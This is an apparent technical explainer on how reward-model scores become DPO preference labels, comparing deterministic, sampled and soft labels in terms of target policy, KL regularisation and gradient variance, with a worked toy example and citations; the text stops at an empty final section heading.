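# Deterministic and sampled preference labels from a reward model: what each does to DPO training, and what an oracle-labelled run shows

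## How a reward model's scores become preference labels for DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as the winner. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers people in the way they like. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers have used DPO or one of its variants on models including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B.

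In the original recipe, people supply the labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that human judgments are expensive, while extra responses cost little to generate. Most popular datasets now take their labels from another model, often a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score.

The reward model scores two responses, but standard DPO needs one of them labelled as the winner. The developer can always pick the higher-scoring response, or convert the scores into win probabilities and draw the winner at random, so that a slightly worse response sometimes wins. The developer can also train on the probabilities directly, without picking a winner. The choice affects both the policy that DPO is optimizing toward and the variance of its gradient.

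### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number after the model has read a prompt and a response. Developers train it on comparisons, so they need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

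Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0. The difference inside the last bracket is the reward gap.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and larger gaps make the preference more reliable. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. The textbook also warns that the Bradley-Terry model is a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and that a reward model is a proxy rather than a measuring instrument.

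Training the reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is logistic regression on reward differences. The size of the gap between two scores therefore corresponds to a predicted probability. For example, a gap of 1 corresponds to a prediction that people would pick the higher-scoring response about 73 times in 100. The prediction may be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often people really pick that response, but training does aim to make it match. A developer who looks only at which score is higher discards this probability.

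Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reward model scores them 3, 2 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so A beats B with probability 0.73. B beats C with probability 0.88 (a gap of 2), and A beats C with probability 0.95 (a gap of 3).

### From scores to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. In this literature a "policy" is a language model regarded as a rule that gives each response y to a prompt x some probability π(y | x). The goal, known as the KL-regularised objective, is to find the policy that maximises

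average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy produces. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

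In the toy case, the reference policy assigns A, B and C a probability of one third each, so any difference between their probabilities after training comes from the labels.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes each reference probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, more steeply when β is small. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. For a real language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to estimate, so the formula is of little direct use. DPO avoids the problem by turning the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

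r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Z term depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two responses to the same prompt it cancels, which leaves

reward gap = β · { log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] }

The part in curly brackets is the policy margin, which measures how much more the policy favours y₁ over y₂, in log-probability, than the reference policy does. Every policy therefore implies a reward gap for every pair and, through the Bradley-Terry model, a probability that y₁ wins. If training moved the toy policy from one third each to one half for A and one quarter each for B and C, the margin of A over B would be log 2, about 0.69. With β = 1, the policy would imply that A beats B with probability 0.67, slightly below the reward model's 0.73.

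The DPO loss for one labelled pair is the reward model's training loss with this implied gap in place of the difference in scores:

loss = −log σ(β · policy margin of the winner over the loser)

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, all margins are zero, and the loss is log 2 for every pair. The loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The gradient puts the most weight on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly.

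DPO trains by maximum likelihood, which picks the model under which the observed data would have been most probable. The data here are the preference labels, and the derivation treats each one as a random draw. Rafailov and colleagues describe the dataset as comparisons "sampled from" the Bradley-Terry distribution. With human labellers, this is an assumption about people, who do disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, though perhaps not in the pattern the formula predicts. When a reward model supplies the labels, the developer chooses whether the code draws each one at random.

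### Three labelling rules and one temperature

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* writes the DPO loss in a form that makes the options easy to compare. Let u be β times the policy margin of y₁ over y₂, and let a be the label, equal to 1 if y₁ wins and 0 if y₂ wins. Then

loss = −a · log σ(u) − (1 − a) · log(1 − σ(u))

When a is 1 the second term is zero, and when a is 0 the first term is zero, so with a binary label the loss always reduces to the one above. The labelling rules differ only in the value they assign to a.

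A deterministic label always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred. For A against B it sets a = 1, whether A's score is 2.01 or 30. For a sampled label, the developer draws a from the Bradley-Terry probability, so a = 1 with probability 0.73 and a = 0 otherwise. In a hundred independent draws for this pair, B would win about 27. A soft label is the probability itself, a = 0.73. It keeps both terms in the loss, so each comparison pulls the model mostly towards A and partly towards B.

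A single setting connects these rules. Divide the reward gap by a number T, the label temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / T)

At T = 1 this is the plain Bradley-Terry draw. As T approaches 0, even a small gap becomes very large, so every probability goes to 0 or 1 and the draw becomes the deterministic rule, except for exact ties, which remain coin flips at any temperature. As T grows, the scores matter less and all labels approach coin flips. Soft labels follow the same formula and also become deterministic as T approaches 0. The numbers for the toy scores are as follows, and the last column assumes that the three pairs are equally common.

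| Label temperature | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Sampled labels that contradict the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 27.6% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 45.0% |

The last column is the disagreement rate, the share of labels that contradict the reward model's own ranking. At T = 1, it is the average of the three pairs' chances of a contradicting label, which are 26.9%, 11.9% and 4.7%. Papers often call this quantity the noise rate, as *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) does. "Noise" describes labelling mistakes better than sampled labels, because how often sampled labels contradict the ranking depends on the size of the reward gap. Contradictions are common between A and B and rare between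 A and C. Deterministic labels don't show this difference, since they record "A beats B" and "A beats C" in the same way.

The disagreement rate also depends on which pairs the developer compares. A pipeline that kept only the best and worst responses would compare only A with C, and at T = 1 fewer than 5% of its sampled labels would contradict the ranking. The choice between deterministic and sampled labels matters more when many of the pairs have close scores.

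### What published pipelines do

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters over several rounds. From the second round on, the latest version wrote two responses to each prompt, and a reward model called Starling-RM-34B scored both. Response y₁ wins if r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂). They don't explain this rule, since their subject is how to stop the responses from growing longer with every round. Elsewhere they class their method among those in which a reward model determines preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, although their rule uses only the order of the scores.

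Other pipelines sample more responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In one *BEACON* (2025) set-up, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, a Skywork reward model scores them, and the top one becomes the preferred response and the bottom one the dispreferred. *WildReward* (2026) does the same with four responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) with scores from a reward model that grades against rubrics. Choosing the pair this way also fixes its label, which may be why it hardly looks like a decision about labels. A developer could pick the same two responses and then sample which one is labelled preferred.

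Some preference datasets are labelled without scores. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The label depends only on which model generated the response, so the smaller model's response is labelled as rejected even when it is the better one.

Some released models have also been trained with soft labels. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's technical report on a family of small models, describes an online form of DPO in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt during training. A pairwise reward model takes the conversation with both responses and estimates the probability that one is better than the other. It doesn't score each response separately, but this probability plays the same role as σ(reward gap). The developers kept both terms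 of the DPO loss, one for each possible winner, and weighted them by the pairwise model's probability. They also adjusted that model's temperature, which acts as the label temperature, to calibrate the probabilities. The label was still deterministic when a response fell into an infinite loop, because that response automatically lost.

The Ministral developers report that online preference optimisation significantly improved agreement with human preferences over both supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO. That comparison also changes where the responses come from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the soft labels.

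Theoretical work tends to sample the preference label. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a process that draws a prompt, draws two responses, and then picks the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Its theorems give the conditions under which a training step makes a response more likely, in terms of that response's true chance of winning. A pipeline that always picks the higher-scoring response replaces that chance with 0 or 1 for every pair, so a developer cannot apply the theorems to it using the reward model's own probabilities.

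The scores in that analysis come from what Kim and colleagues call an oracle reward function, which they assume is correct. An oracle-labelled run is a training run whose labels come from this kind of source, often a gold reward model, which researchers treat as the truth. They use such runs to remove the labeller's errors from the experiment. They must still choose a rule for turning scores into labels, so the result is not necessarily an upper bound on what real labels could achieve. For example, *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) uses a simulated expert that has access to the true values but samples its answers from a Bradley-Terry model to imitate a human expert's inconsistency. If the simulated expert always chose the item with the higher value, it would still be an oracle, but the learner would train on different labels.

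## What policy DPO aims at under each labelling rule

With unlimited data, a labelling rule affects DPO only through q, the share of each pair's labels that mark the first response as the winner. For A against B in the toy case, q is 0.73 with sampled labels at T = 1 and exactly 1 with deterministic labels. The q values, β and the reference policy together determine the policy DPO aims at.

### The minimum for one pair

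Averaging the two-term DPO loss over many labels for the same pair replaces the label a with its average, q:

expected loss = −q · log σ(u) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(u))

As before, u is β times the policy margin of y₁ over y₂. The slope of this loss with respect to u is σ(u) − q. It is negative while the policy's implied win probability is below q and positive once it is above q, so for any q strictly between 0 and 1 the loss has a single minimum, at

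σ(β · policy margin) = q

Solving for the margin gives

policy margin = (1/β) · log[q / (1 − q)]

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of a win. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a predictor minimises the expected loss only if it equals the log-odds of the preference probability for essentially every pair. They define the log-odds as infinite when the probability is 0 or 1.

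With sampled labels, q = σ(reward gap / T), and the log-odds are simply the reward gap divided by T. Therefore

policy margin = reward gap / (βT)

With soft labels, DPO aims at the same policy as with sampled labels. The loss is linear in the label a, so training on the probability gives the same expected loss as training on many labels sampled from it.

The KL-regularised optimum has a policy margin of reward gap / β, so DPO with sampled or soft labels aims at that optimum when the label temperature T is 1. At any other temperature, it aims at the optimum for a KL penalty of βT instead of β.

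This derivation treats each pair separately, but a single policy has to fit all the pairs, and its margin for A over C must equal its margin for A over B plus its margin for B over C. Reward gaps add up in the same way (1 + 2 = 3 in the toy case), so one policy can reach all three minima. Wills and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model requires exactly this additivity, so for any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero.

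Not every noisy labeller meets this requirement. Suppose a labeller picks the better response 90% of the time, whatever the gap. Every pair then has log-odds of about 2.2, but the requirement would put A over C at about 4.4, the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. DPO would settle on a compromise in which A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.84 each, and A beats C with probability 0.96. Sampled labels are therefore not equivalent to deterministic labels with a fixed share flipped at random, even when the two have the same disagreement rate. A pairwise model that doesn't score each response separately, like the one in the Ministral pipeline, can also break the requirement.

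### Deterministic labels have no finite optimum

If y₁ always wins, q = 1 and the expected loss reduces to −log σ(u). Its slope, σ(u) − 1, is negative for every u, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as u grows and no finite margin is optimal. The loss is 0.69 at u = 0, 0.31 at u = 1, 0.007 at u = 5 and 0.00005 at u = 10. Raising β doesn't create a finite optimum, because β times the margin can grow without limit for any positive β.

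Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive this result by starting from the reward. If people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. With an infinite gap, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives y′ a probability of zero, however large the KL coefficient. The regularisation gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic, and it has no effect at the limit.

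They trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise the average log-odds of beating a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.996 increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73. Log-odds have no upper limit, so for a response that always wins, the possible gain outweighs any finite penalty.

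Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF still works when each pair has one label and every observed preference is 0 or 1 because the reward model underfits. Its ideal scores would be infinite, but regularisation during its training keeps them finite, so the policy trained on those scores stays closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection. Their argument is relevant to pipelines that label with a reward model, because these already have finite reward gaps. Sampled labels preserve those gaps in DPO's target, while deterministic labels replace each one with an infinite gap.

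Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1. In the notation used here, the loss for one labelled pair becomes

loss = (policy margin of the winner over the loser − 1/(2β))²

IPO's squared loss is smallest at a margin of 1/(2β) and rises on either side of it. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a deterministic preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO pushes this probability towards 1 at all three values of β.

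Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained policies over three responses. Each pair had one label and the labels gave a consistent ranking, as in the toy case with deterministic labels. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every regularisation strength they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform reference when the regularisation was strong. The policies had three parameters, and they left tests on language models to later work.

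### The outcome for A, B and C

The toy case has scores of 3, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The objective is expected reward minus KL. The reference policy scores 1.67 on this objective, since its expected reward is 1.67 and its KL is zero. The table gives the policy that DPO aims at for each label temperature when the data cover all three pairs.

| Label temperature | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
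|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.81 |

At T = 1 the policy is the KL-regularised optimum, so it has the highest objective value. The deterministic limit has the highest expected reward, 3.00 against 2.64, but its KL penalty is almost three times as large, so its objective value is lower.

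Deterministic labels suit a developer who trusts the scores completely and cares only about expected reward. If the developer wants the KL penalty, perhaps because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, sampled or soft labels at T = 1 are the better choice. An experiment that treats the labelling reward model as the truth and reports only its average score will tend to favour deterministic labels for this reason alone.

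Sampled labels can also produce a target policy close to the one deterministic labels produce. With sampled labels at T = 1 and β lowered to 0.1, the target policy gives A a probability above 0.9999. Under sampled labels, β sets where the target lies between the reference policy and the best response, whereas under deterministic labels the target is the best response at any β.

IPO restores that choice, but it doesn't reproduce the regularised optimum. With deterministic labels and β = 1, its target for A, B and C is about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The policy margins of A over B and of B over C are both one third, even though the second reward gap is twice the first. The labels don't contain that difference, so no loss could recover it from labels on these three responses alone.

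### The order of rewards and the size of the gaps

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much of a reward function a learner can recover from unlimited data of different kinds. They compared two kinds of labeller that choose between sequences of an agent's actions: a noiseless one, which always picks the sequence with the higher total reward, and a noisy one, which follows the Bradley-Terry formula and so makes more mistakes when the totals are close.

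Noisy labels are more informative than noiseless ones. If the learner can see comparisons between any two possible fragments of behaviour, noisy labels determine the reward of every possible step. With unlimited data, the learner sees each comparison many times and can infer the size of the reward gap from how often the lower-reward fragment wins. Noiseless labels give the same answer every time, so they always leave the overall scale of the rewards unknown, and in some environments they determine little more than the order of the rewards.

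Sampled labels determine every reward gap, leaving unknown only a constant added to all the scores for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so DPO doesn't need it. Deterministic labels are the same whether responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 2.9 and 0. In the second case, the regularised optimum at β = 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03, so B should be nearly as common as A. A developer who has only the deterministic labels can't know which set of scores is right, and so which policy to aim for.

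Ranking the responses isn't enough for choices under uncertainty either. If responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, always giving B has a higher average score (2) than giving A half the time and C half the time (1.5). If B scored 1 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the mixture of A and C would be better. The ranking is enough when the only task is to find the single best response to each prompt.

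Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Labels with a flat 10% error rate, for example, reveal only the order of the responses, not the size of the reward gaps between them. Labels sampled from a reward model have the required form of noise because the code draws them from the formula, but they reflect that model's gaps, which may differ from those people would report.

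### One label per pair, and training that stops

Real preference datasets usually contain one label for each pair. The observed share q is then 0 or 1 for every pair, even if the code drew the label at random. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately will push each margin towards infinity, in the direction its label favours. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the true preference is 0.8. A few labels can easily all favour the stronger response, and the policy that best fits them then gives the weaker response a probability of zero. With three labels, this happens about half the time.

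In the toy case, with one sampled label for each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons about 70% of the time. DPO then pushes the policy toward putting all its probability on A, as it does with deterministic labels. B wins both its comparisons about 24% of the time, and DPO then pushes the policy toward putting all its probability on B, which is worse than the deterministic outcome on both reward and objective. C wins both in fewer than 1% of cases. In the remaining 6%, the labels form a cycle and the best fit is the reference policy.

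The advantage of sampling therefore depends on the policy being able to learn how often each response wins, either from repeated labels for the same pair or from labels redrawn during training. For A against B alone, ten draws leave only a 4% chance that B never wins. For A against C alone, even twenty draws leave a 38% chance that C never wins, so pairs with wide gaps need many more labels than pairs with narrow ones.

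Generalisation across pairs can have the same effect. If many prompts have pairs that the policy represents similarly, with reward gaps near 1, about 27 in 100 of their sampled labels will go against the ranking. A policy that can't memorise each pair then has to learn a moderate margin for all of them. How far large language models behave like this is an empirical question. Wills and colleagues give guarantees for finite data, but for score models with clipped outputs, which can't produce infinite margins.

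A linear scorer, which computes a score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, shows how generalisation affects training under each rule. Suppose that the reward model's scores are also a weighted sum of those features. Deterministic labels are then separable, which means some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. Scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, but their direction converges. Once the margins are large, the pairs with the smallest margins contribute nearly all the remaining loss, so training tends to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of weights.

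Deterministic labels can give some information about relative reward gaps when many different pairs share features. Each label rules out some directions for the weights, and enough varied pairs can leave only the right direction. But the labels never determine the overall scale, and without it β can't set a distance from the reference policy. Given enough pairs, sampled labels aren't separable, so the best-fitting weights are finite and have a definite direction and scale.

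Training also stops after a finite number of steps, so no real model reaches an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit this kind of overfitting. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the stopping point. Suppose that updates to a pair become negligible once the slope of its loss with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance ε. The slope has size β · σ(−β · margin), so training on a pair with a fixed winner stops at

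policy margin = (1/β) · log(β/ε − 1)

The margin in this formula depends on β and ε, but not on the reward gap. The tolerance ε is a single number that stands for the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the length of the run. When β is below 2ε, the slope starts below ε and the policy hardly moves. The margin peaks when β is about 4.6 times ε and falls as β increases further.

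Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent. The final KL per token rose from 0.54 at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at even smaller values of β the policy stayed near the reference. If β worked only as a KL coefficient, the smallest value should have produced the largest departure from the reference. The usual optimiser, AdamW, partly hides the effect by rescaling the updates, though Kruzhilov still found it at very small β.

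Under deterministic labels, β doesn't affect the target policy, but it does affect how far a real run moves toward it. With ε = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimates, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut the margin in the formula by a factor of about 5. With sampled labels and a run long enough to reach the optimum, the factor would be 10. A developer who trains on deterministic labels controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy through the combination of β, the learning rate and the number of steps.

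### β, label temperature and the units of the scores

In the formula margin = reward gap / (βT), a change in the reward gap, β or T can be offset by changing another of the three. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the labels as dividing the temperature by 10. If a reward model scored A, B and C as 30, 20 and 0, sampling at T = 1 would label A as better than B 99.995% of the time, so the labels would be almost deterministic. "Sampled at T = 1" therefore means little unless one knows how large the reward model's gaps usually are.

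Training with the Bradley-Terry loss sets the scale of the reward model's scores, so a gap of 1 between two responses predicts a 73% win rate. Rescaling the scores afterwards, or averaging them with scores from elsewhere, changes that scale, and the developer has to choose T again.

Kruzhilov describes the same exchange for human labellers. He writes the probability that the winner beats the loser as σ(reward gap / s), where s is the scale of the annotators' noise, and writes λ for the coefficient of the KL penalty. Substituting the KL-regularised optimum into this probability gives σ((λ/s) · policy margin). The coefficient in the DPO loss is therefore

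β = λ / s

The usual derivation of DPO sets s to 1, which makes β equal to the KL coefficient. In general, β is the KL coefficient divided by s, and Kruzhilov points out that the two can't be estimated separately from preference data unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. Very consistent annotators and a weak KL penalty can produce the same β as erratic annotators and a strong penalty.

When a reward model supplies the labels, the noise scale is easy to separate out because it is the label temperature T, which the developer chose, and the scores have known units. To aim at the optimum for a KL coefficient λ, the developer sets β = λ/T. For example, if labels are drawn at T = 2 and the desired coefficient is 1, β should be 0.5. As T approaches 0, the required β grows without limit, so no finite β is right for deterministic labels.

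The DPO loss is also a poor way to compare runs, because it depends on β and the margin only through their product. A run with twice the β and half the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained two models on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant makes the difference visible without changing the optimum.

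### Failures that remain when the labels are right

If the labels are sampled at T = 1, the reward model is correct and the data are unlimited, DPO aims for the right margins. These margins measure change relative to the reference policy, so the worse response may remain more probable after training if it was much more probable under the reference policy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build their argument on this case. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, A's reward is higher by 1, β = 1, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 1%. The regularised optimum multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7, which raises its probability to 2.7%. The DPO loss is then at its minimum, but the policy still gives B 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the policies that have moved towards the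 better response but still favour the worse one. This space exists for any pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly, and it contains the optimum when the reference policy's log-probability gap in favour of the worse response exceeds the reward gap divided by β.

They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if this never happens in the data. The minimiser derivation doesn't support that conclusion for sampled labels. DPO and RLHF then have the same optimal margin, reward gap / β, whatever the reference policy prefers, so they agree even when both favour B. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would favour the worse response here, as the correct balance between reward and penalty. They describe DPO as a method that keeps pushing up the margin of a fixed winner, which fits deterministic labels. With those labels, DPO's target differs from RLHF's whether or not their condition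 holds.

A developer who wants A to be the more likely response still won't get it from the regularised objective with this reference policy and β = 1. Training on deterministic labels would eventually make A more likely than B, because the margin can grow without limit. It would be slow, because the weight on the pair falls from one half at the start to about 1% by the time A and B are equally likely. Lowering β would also work, as would the explicit constraint that Yang and colleagues add to the objective.

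A second failure concerns responses missing from the comparisons. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If the toy dataset compares A with B but never includes C, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 minimizes the loss. A policy with probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90 also minimizes it, even though C is the worst response, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. IPO has the same weakness, since its squared loss also depends only on the margin between the two compared responses.

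Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a stronger version. In their analysis, the reference policy supplies the responses. Unless it gives enough probability to everything the trained policy might produce, DPO can't guarantee good performance, and its KL from the reference can be infinite. Earlier constructions of this kind assumed deterministic preferences, but they assume bounded rewards and Bradley-Terry sampling, so the failure in their proof doesn't come from the labelling rule. RLHF avoids this failure because it measures the KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates, so the penalty would reflect any sudden rise in C. Their hybrid method adds that measurement to DPO, and it beat plain DPO on a summarisation task in both win rate and KL from the reference.

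## How the labelling rule changes the signal and variance of the gradient

With unlimited data, DPO's target depends only on the average label for each pair. A real run has a limited number of labels, so a rule with the right average can still give a poor policy if the individual labels vary too much around it.

### The gradient for one label

Differentiating the two-term DPO loss with respect to the policy margin gives

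gradient = −β · (a − σ(β · policy margin))

Gradient descent pushes the margin in proportion to β · (a − σ(β · policy margin)), which is β times the difference between the label a and the policy's implied win probability. It updates the model's weights in proportion to the same number multiplied by the gradient of the margin. That gradient doesn't depend on the label, so the labelling rule affects an update only through a.

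A soft label sets a = q, which gives a push of β(q − σ(β · policy margin)). Sampled labels average q, so their average push is the same. Each draw is 0 or 1, however, so the push has a variance of

β² · q(1 − q)

This variance doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't shrink as training goes on. Suppose the policy has reached the Bradley-Terry target for A against C, where q = 0.95. About 95 in 100 sampled labels then push the margin towards A by 0.05β, and the other 5 push it towards C by 0.95β. The pushes cancel on average, but a run with a constant learning rate keeps fluctuating around the target. With soft labels, the push on this pair is zero.

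A deterministic label sets a = 1 when y₁ has the higher score. Relabelling the same pair always gives the same gradient, so this rule adds no variance. But the gradient coefficient exceeds the Bradley-Terry average by β(1 − q) throughout training. Because of this bias, no finite margin is optimal.

The gradient also varies because each batch contains only some of the prompts and responses, and different pairs produce different gradients. Soft and deterministic labels remove the randomness of the label draw but not this variation between pairs.

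### Close and distant pairs at the start of training

At the start of training, every margin is zero, so the implied win probability is one half. The table gives the push towards the higher-scoring response for four reward gaps at T = 1. The last column gives the number of independent sampled labels needed for the average push to be two standard errors from zero, a common rough threshold for telling signal from noise.

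| Reward gap | q | Average push, sampled or soft | Standard deviation, sampled | Push, deterministic | Sampled labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05β | 0.50β | 0.5β | about 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23β | 0.44β | 0.5β | 15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38β | 0.32β | 0.5β | 3 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.45β | 0.21β | 0.5β | 1 |

When the reward gap is 0.2, the noise in one sampled label is ten times the signal. Even in a batch of 64 such pairs all acting on the same weights, the standard error of the average push would be 0.06β, slightly more than the signal. When the gap is 3, a single sampled label usually favours the higher-reward response. Deterministic labels push both pairs equally hard, which is about ten times the Bradley-Terry average for the gap of 0.2 but only 1.1 times for the gap of 3.

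Writing ε for the chance that a sampled label contradicts the ranking, 1 − q, the number in the last column is

16 · ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)²

The denominator approaches zero as the label probability approaches 1/2. For small gaps the formula is close to 16 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. Changing β doesn't affect that number, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally, but changing the label temperature T does. A gap of 1 requires 15 labels at T = 1, 3 at T = 0.5 and 63 at T = 2. Lowering T also moves the target further from the reference policy, unless the developer raises β to compensate.

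A policy can therefore learn a ranking from fewer deterministic labels, but with enough labels, sampling gives a better estimate of the win probability q. A deterministic label has a squared error of (1 − q)², while the average of n sampled labels has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n. The sampled average is more accurate once n exceeds q/(1 − q), which equals exp(reward gap) at T = 1. It needs 2 labels for a gap of 0.2, 3 for a gap of 1, 8 for a gap of 2 and 21 for a gap of 3. For near-ties, a few sampled labels estimate the probability better than a deterministic label does, even though establishing which response is better takes hundreds. For wide gaps, rounding a probability such as 0.95 up to 1 adds little error, so many sampled labels are needed to improve on it.

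Deterministic labels also magnify small mistakes in the reward model. If an error in the scores turns a gap of 0.2 into −0.2, the soft label moves from 0.55 to 0.45, but the deterministic label moves from 1 to 0. DPO then trains the policy towards the wrong response as strongly as if the gap had been large.

### Labels redrawn at each pass and labels drawn once

A developer who samples labels can draw them once and save them with the dataset, or draw a new label each time training reaches a pair. The two methods are identical in a run that makes one pass through the data. They are also equivalent in online training, where the model generates new responses at each step and rarely trains on the same pair twice.

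If the code redraws the label on each of K passes, the average label still has a mean of q, but its variance falls to q(1 − q)/K. For A against B, three passes reduce the standard deviation of the average label from 0.44 to 0.26. With more passes, the training signal approaches that of the soft label.

A saved label is the same on every pass, so extra passes don't reduce its error. Extra passes give the policy more chances to memorise the label, and with only one label per pair, the DPO loss puts no limit on the margin.

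Redrawing labels takes almost no compute, since it requires only the stored scores and a random number. But a developer with the scores can also compute the soft label, which gives the same average gradient with no sampling variance. The main reason to redraw would be that the training software accepts only binary labels. If that software allows weights, the developer can get the soft-label loss exactly by entering each pair twice, once with y₁ as the winner at weight q and once with y₂ as the winner at weight 1 − q.

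### A formal ordering of soft and sampled labels

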